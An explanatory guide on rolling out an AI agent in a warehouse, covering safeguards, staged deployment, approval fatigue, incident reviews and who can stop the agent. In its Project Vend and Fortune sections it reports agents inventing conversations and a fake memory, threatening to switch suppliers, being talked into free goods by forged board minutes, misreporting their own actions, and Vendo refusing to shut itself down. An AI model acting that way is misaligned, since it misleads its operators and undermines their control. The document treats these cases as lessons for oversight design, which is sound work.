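With five attempts, retrying works almost as well as choosing the right repair first, so the warehouse hardly needs anything more complicated for harmless lookups. Choosing the right repair is worth the effort for purchases, because every careless attempt can buy more goods. Babu and Agrawal recommend more caution, and possibly human confirmation, for tools with irreversible effects.

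When tools returned wrong but plausible data, the self-healing design with its verifier let no errors through, while designs without a verifier returned wrong answers in 13% to 18% of runs. The self-healing design would probably let some errors through in real work, because the wrong data came from a few fixed templates. In a small test with a live model, retrying, replanning and self-healing all completed every task, so the test could not show which was best.

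### Reviewers who approve by habit

Escalation can address all three breakdowns, but it depends on a person paying attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid software testers, it replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was arguing for the automatic check, and the testers may have cared less than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

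Reviewers on real projects also approve more of the code written by AI agents as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code. They approved 27.9% of it in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

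Approval requests are also often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether an action can be undone. A useful request to the warehouse supervisor would read "Order 12 pallets of water? The usual order is four. Cancellation is free until 18:00."

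The warehouse should send few alerts, and the important ones should hold the action until someone answers. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large hospital where staff received an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, 92% of them unimportant, and the hospital had to redesign the system. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders 1%.

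In a study cited by *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those with fewer than ten. By this standard, the warehouse's limit of 20 escalations a day, shared among three people, looks reasonable. It is also far below one alarm every ten minutes, the upper limit in a guideline for industrial control rooms. Only about a third of the 37 consoles surveyed in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) met that guideline.

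Alerts also come in bursts. Staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion there, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from HSE, the British safety regulator. The guidance recommends that every alarm have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. If a haulier cancels 15 trucks, the supervisor should get a single alert listing all 15.

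This evidence shows a weakness in the requirement sheet. Once the agent has used up its error budget, staff must approve every order, and they would probably soon do so by habit. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review but only 3% of single requests. This may be because plans give people more to disagree with, but the warehouse could still try having staff review one list of orders per supplier, with unusual quantities at the top. It should also rotate reviewers and occasionally add a deliberately wrong order to the list to measure how many they catch. The scaffold would block these test orders from being sent, even if a reviewer approved them.

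### Safeguards for the warehouse agent

These thresholds are based on the requirement sheet and the warehouse's normal volume, so another operator would need different ones. The operator should deliberately trigger each safeguard during a rehearsal to confirm that it works and to see what the agent does next.

| Safeguard | Threshold | What happens | Mainly limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | $5,000 per order, $25,000 in any two hours or one night | The scaffold refuses the order | Spiralling, overreaction |
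| Quantity limit | More than twice what the reorder formula gives | The order waits for a person | Overreaction |
| Rate limit | One order per case, two unanswered emails per recipient a day | The scaffold blocks the next one | Spiralling |
| Narrow permissions | Any deletion, or a change to more than one stock record | The database refuses | Overreaction |
| Delay | 30 minutes for promises, disputes and threats, or until 06:30 at night | The scaffold checks the facts again, and staff can cancel | Spiralling, overreaction |
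| Loop detector | Five identical results in a row | Next check in an hour | Stalling |
| Progress heartbeat | 30 minutes without a verified closed case while cases wait | Clean restart, then a call to the person on duty if nothing closes within ten minutes | Stalling |
| Circuit breaker | Three failed calls in a row to one portal | No calls to it for ten minutes, then one test | Overreaction, spiralling |
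| Checkpoint | After every confirmed step | The scaffold saves the case | Stalling |
| Clean restart | A failed heartbeat, or two blocked emails to one supplier in a day | New run with open cases, recent emails and sourced notes | Spiralling, stalling |
| Ledger and reconciliation | No confirmation within one minute, and a full comparison every hour | The scaffold looks up the order and blocks repeats | Spiralling |
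| Undo | A duplicate in the supplier's records, less than four hours old | The scaffold cancels it | Spiralling, overreaction |
| Escalation | An outcome unknown for an hour, or a case too costly to get wrong | One alert per cause, at most 20 a day | All three |

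## Moving in stages to unattended work

Safeguards limit the damage from a failure, but the operator still has to decide how much work to give the agent. In a staged rollout, the operator gives the agent authority in small steps and takes some back when it does badly. The agent should first pass the short tests and at least one rehearsal, so that the operator finds faults such as duplicate orders after a timeout before they affect live cases.

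### The six stages

In a replay, the agent works through past cases with the data as it stood at the time, and staff compare its decisions with what happened. In shadow running, it gets live cases alongside the staff, but the scaffold records its actions instead of carrying them out. The agent then starts to act, at first with a person approving every action and later only exceptions, such as large orders. After that it works unattended on a small share of cases, including at night, and finally on most or all of them. The permanent safeguards stay on throughout, so even in the last stage an unusually large order needs a person's approval.

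| Stage | What it reveals | What it hides | Move on when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Misread policies, weak spots by supplier or season | How people react to the agent | Harmful decisions are within the target | The agent misses the target (back to short tests) |
| Shadow running | Trouble with live data | Whether its actions work, and what follows from them | The agent is wrong in under 2% of cases | Live cases differ from the replayed ones |
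| Approval of every action | Real tool faults, real suppliers' replies | Night work, and errors that reviewers quietly correct | Harmful proposals are within the target, and reviewers catch 90% of planted errors | Harmful proposals reach twice the target in a week |
| Approval of exceptions | Errors in routine work | The agent's judgement in hard cases, which people still decide | Three weeks within every target on the sheet | Half the error budget is gone within ten days |
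| Unattended, small share | Breakdowns in long runs, recovery with nobody around | Heavy load, unusual suppliers | One full three-week run with every recovery on time | Any irreversible error or late recovery |
| Wider release | Load, and errors that repeat across many products | Slow decline, once staff no longer do the same work | – | The error budget runs out |

During shadow running, the agent's orders never take effect, so the notes in its memory soon describe deliveries that nobody booked. The scaffold has to start each case from the orders that staff actually placed, which means that this stage tests single decisions and gives little evidence about long runs. Agreement with staff can also be misleading, because both may have relied on the same bad forecast, so someone should check a sample of the cases where they agreed.

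Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, advises large firms to shadow-run the entire company by letting an AI run a copy of the business alongside the real one and seeing where it fails (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

Approving every action would take warehouse staff seven and a half hours a day, about one full-time job, at 30 seconds for each of 300 reorders and three minutes for each of 100 delivery problems. The scaffold must save the agent's proposal before a reviewer edits it. Otherwise, the records will show the reviewer's corrections as the agent's work.

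### Thirteen weeks at the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse operator goes through the stages like this:

| Weeks | Stage | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replay of cases from the past year | 2,800 | 5 harmful decisions |
| 2–3 | Shadow running | 5,600 | 392 disagreements, with the agent wrong in 88 and staff wrong in 44 |
| 4–5 | Approval of every action | 5,600 | 11 harmful proposals, and reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted errors |
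| 6–8 | Approval of exceptions, about 60 a day | 8,400 | 17 harmful errors, none irreversible |
| 9–11 | Unattended for 4 of 40 suppliers | 840 | 1 harmful error, fixed within three hours |
| 12–13 | Unattended for 20 of 40 suppliers | 2,000 by Wednesday of week 13 | The error budget runs out |

From week 9, the cases that are not unattended stay at approval of exceptions, so the agent still handles all 400 a day.

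These results are weak evidence about the error rate. Eleven harmful proposals in 5,600 cases is 0.2%, within the 0.25% target, but the true rate could be as high as 0.33%. The 840 unattended cases are too few to confirm the target, even with no errors. They are still useful because they include three weeks of nights and weekends, when the agent has to recover by itself.

On the Friday of week 12, a drinks supplier emails a new price list with a note at the bottom that cases will now hold 12 bottles instead of 24. The agent misses the note and assumes the much lower case prices are a promotion. From Monday to Wednesday, it orders the usual number of cases for 24 products and gets half the bottles it needs. The stock database still counts 24 bottles per case, so the shelves look full on screen. At 09:00 on Thursday, the shift supervisor finds the first empty shelves.

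No safeguard stopped the orders, because nearly all the safeguards are upper limits and the agent was buying too little. By the time an emergency delivery arrives on Friday, all 24 products have run out. Lost sales and express freight come to $3,100, within the $5,000 limit for one incident. But each product that runs out counts as a harmful error, and the agent had already made nine in this 30-day period, so the total is now 33, over the error budget of 30.

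The purchasing manager stops the agent's ordering at 09:20, and staff take over for the day. From Friday, they approve every order for the remaining 19 days of the period, as the rule on the requirement sheet specifies. The agent keeps handling delivery problems as before.

The purchasing manager applies the rule, even though the head of operations objects that the cause was one misread email, which staff corrected within a day, and that approving some 5,700 reorder decisions will take almost 50 hours. The objection is fair, and full approval might not even catch the next error of this kind, since the quantities looked normal. But the incident exposed a class of mistakes that had no safeguard, and a budget that managers waive the first time it runs out does little to limit errors. If counting 24 shelves as 24 errors seems too harsh, the operator can change the sheet before the next period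 starts.

Meanwhile, the scaffold gets two new checks. It reads the number of bottles per case from the supplier's portal before each order, and it holds any order for less than half of what the reorder formula gives. After the 19 days, the agent spends a week at approval of exceptions and then resumes unattended work with its original four suppliers.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's Project Vend is one of the best-documented real pilots. For about a month in 2025, an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. People from Andon Labs filled the fridge and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

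Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent sold tungsten cubes below cost, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online. Customers talked it into many discounts. It once announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs. When a real employee said there was no such person, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that a language model can't do that, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

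The agent returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, in which security explained that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the confusion or how the agent recovered. A deployer who saw only that service was back to normal would not have known that the recovery involved another false memory.

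In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools. It could now track customers and orders, see what it had paid for each item, and collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was requiring it to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but were more realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

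A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was supposed to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights Cash and Claudius chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Cash shared Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A third agent, which only designed and sold merchandise, worked better, probably because its job was clearly separate.

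Throughout the second phase, a person had to check every purchase. Human review of outgoing messages at Andon Labs' office machines also stopped an email asking MIT to license its algorithms to a vending business. But an agent can lose money without buying anything. Andon Labs describes an agent that sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The warehouse's approval stage should therefore cover credits, refunds and accepted price rises as well as orders.

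In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try the agent. According to reporter Joanna Stern's account, carried by To Vima, Claudius followed its rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ended with a deficit of more than $1,000.

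The version with Cash in charge was strict again for a while. A journalist then produced a forged company document and board minutes that suspended Cash's authority, and both agents accepted them. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that a full context window had made the agent less able to keep to its goals. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the one its customers use.

The newsroom was unusually hostile, and few suppliers will forge board minutes to get a better price. The change from a handful of users to 70 still matters for any rollout, because in a small unattended stage the agent meets fewer kinds of people and handles fewer cases. The warehouse should therefore include at least one difficult supplier among its first four.

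Later reports are more positive, though most come from Andon Labs. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders say that a newer Sonnet model quotes sensible prices and that the two agents now divide the work well, with Cash running new projects and Claudius handling daily requests. Their actions can still conflict. Cash once told Claudius to leave a purchase alone, but Claudius had already started the checkout and read the message only after paying.

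By June 2026, Petersson had told Fortune that he doubted people could run the vending machine much better. But when about 25 Fortune journalists tested another Andon agent, Vendo, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the event. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson said it does well with a single task but struggles with a hundred at once. With four suppliers, the warehouse agent gets an unattended case about every 36 minutes, which gives almost no evidence of how it would cope on a morning when 15 trucks are late. The operator should rehearse such a morning before the wider release.

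### Companies that brought people back

Many projects never reach the last stage. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI proofs of concept had not led to widespread deployment, according to Lorica. Other companies reached that stage and then had to pull back from it.

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that, by its own figures, its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, equal to the work of 700 full-time staff. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists Klarna among the companies that changed course, though it did so only partly, since it kept the assistant.

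Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been inadequate. A trial that compared call volumes and overtime before and after the bot was introduced could have settled the dispute before anyone lost a job.

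*The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Ford put 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, back on quality work in June 2026. A Ford vice president said the company had wrongly assumed that AI and its existing design requirements would be enough for a high-quality product. The case comes from manufacturing, and the systems involved were automated quality checks rather than agents like those the warehouse uses.

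Illingworth also reports that IBM's HR agent answers 94% of employees' queries. IBM sells such agents, and the figure doesn't show how many of the answers were right.

Reversals seem to be fairly common. Illingworth reports that 32% of US managers have rehired for a role they cut because of AI. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision.

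A company can step back to an earlier stage only while it still has people who can do the work. If the warehouse had dismissed its buyers in week 12, nobody could have taken over the orders in week 13. The warehouse should keep enough experienced staff for full approval at least until the agent has completed several budget periods and one busy season at full release.

### Retesting after a change

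A regression set is a fixed collection of cases the operator reruns after every change to check that nothing has broken. The warehouse's set could contain 40 ordinary cases, ten attempts with each of the six tool faults, and about 20 cases based on past incidents. At the agent's normal pace, these 120 attempts take about seven hours. The set should include only cases the agent already passes reliably, because a failure on any other case may have nothing to do with the change.

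A set this small reliably catches only large problems. If a change makes the agent fail 5% of such cases, the agent has about a 0.2% chance of succeeding in all 120 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. If it fails 1%, the chance is about 30%. A clean result therefore justifies moving on to the other tests the change requires, but the agent should still return to an earlier stage for a while.

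| Change | Return to |
|---|---|
| New model | Shadow running for a week, then shorter versions of the later stages |
| New instructions | Approval of exceptions for a week |
| New or changed tool | Approval of every action with that tool for a week |
| New season or product range | Replay of the same weeks last year, then approval of exceptions for the first week |

A change of model should lead to the longest return to supervised work, since after one such change the Stockholm café went from buying too much to having most of its menu unavailable. Seasonal changes are easier to overlook because the software stays the same. An agent approved for unattended work in spring has never handled live orders in December, so the operator should mark busy periods in the calendar and plan extra supervision for them.

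It also helps to change one thing at a time. Project Vend got new models, tools, instructions and colleagues over the same months, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to its better results. The operator should also keep the previous version ready to restore for as long as the provider offers the old model.

Small edits to the instructions need controls too, because they are easy to make. At Lyft, support experts write the instructions for agents that handle simpler problems. Engineers review them before deployment, and data scientists run the evaluations, according to Lorica. The warehouse could let the purchasing manager write a new rule about frozen deliveries but have the IT technician run the regression set before the rule takes effect.

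### Incident reviews

After any incident that breaks a limit on the sheet, the operator should hold a review within a few days, while people still remember what they saw. Website engineers often keep such reviews blameless, looking for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to punish. This makes staff more willing to admit, for example, that they approved an order without reading it.

The review should rely on the action ledger, emails and suppliers' records, because the agent's own explanation is poor evidence. When staff at Andon Labs asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it used Amazon, it described a nonexistent script for filling shopping carts. When they questioned it, it gave the script's name and five inputs.

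For the missing bottles, the reviewers would establish when the first wrong order went out and what could have revealed the problem sooner, such as the supplier's email stating the change or the sharp fall in case prices. They should then search for the same mistake elsewhere, perhaps by comparing every supplier's current pack sizes with the stock database. At the end of each review, they should add a new case to the regression set and name a person to make the repair by a set date.

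Near misses are worth reviewing too. Wherever a reviewer stopped one of the 11 harmful proposals in weeks 4 and 5, the team could learn from it without the harm occurring. Other problems go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. Andon Labs uses one set of models to read short, overlapping pieces of its agents' messages as they arrive. These models often lack the context to tell whether a statement is true, so a reasoning model periodically reads much longer stretches of the history.

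### Who can stop the agent

The purchasing manager can suspend the agent but works only office hours, so the shift supervisor and the IT technician on call should also be able to suspend it, without needing permission or proof. Only the purchasing manager should be able to restart it. An unnecessary one-hour stop leaves only a small backlog, but the agent could place thousands of dollars of wrong orders in an hour if someone hesitates to stop it.

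The stop must work without the agent's cooperation. When a Fortune journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, it refused. Refusing a stranger may well be right, but an agent that judges such requests can also judge wrongly. During Project Vend, employees used a vote on the new chief executive's name to convince Claudius that one of them, Mihir, had been elected to the job. The project's overseers had to take back control. The warehouse should therefore keep the list of authorised people in the scaffold, where no email or forged document can change it. The stop button should block all tool calls and cancel the agent's access to the suppliers' portals.

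After an agent is stopped, someone has to check the ledger for orders with an unknown outcome, release or cancel the delayed messages, and start ordering by hand within the 24 hours that the stock on the shelves will last. The operator should practise this every few months on a quiet afternoon, and time it from the decision to stop until a person places the first order.
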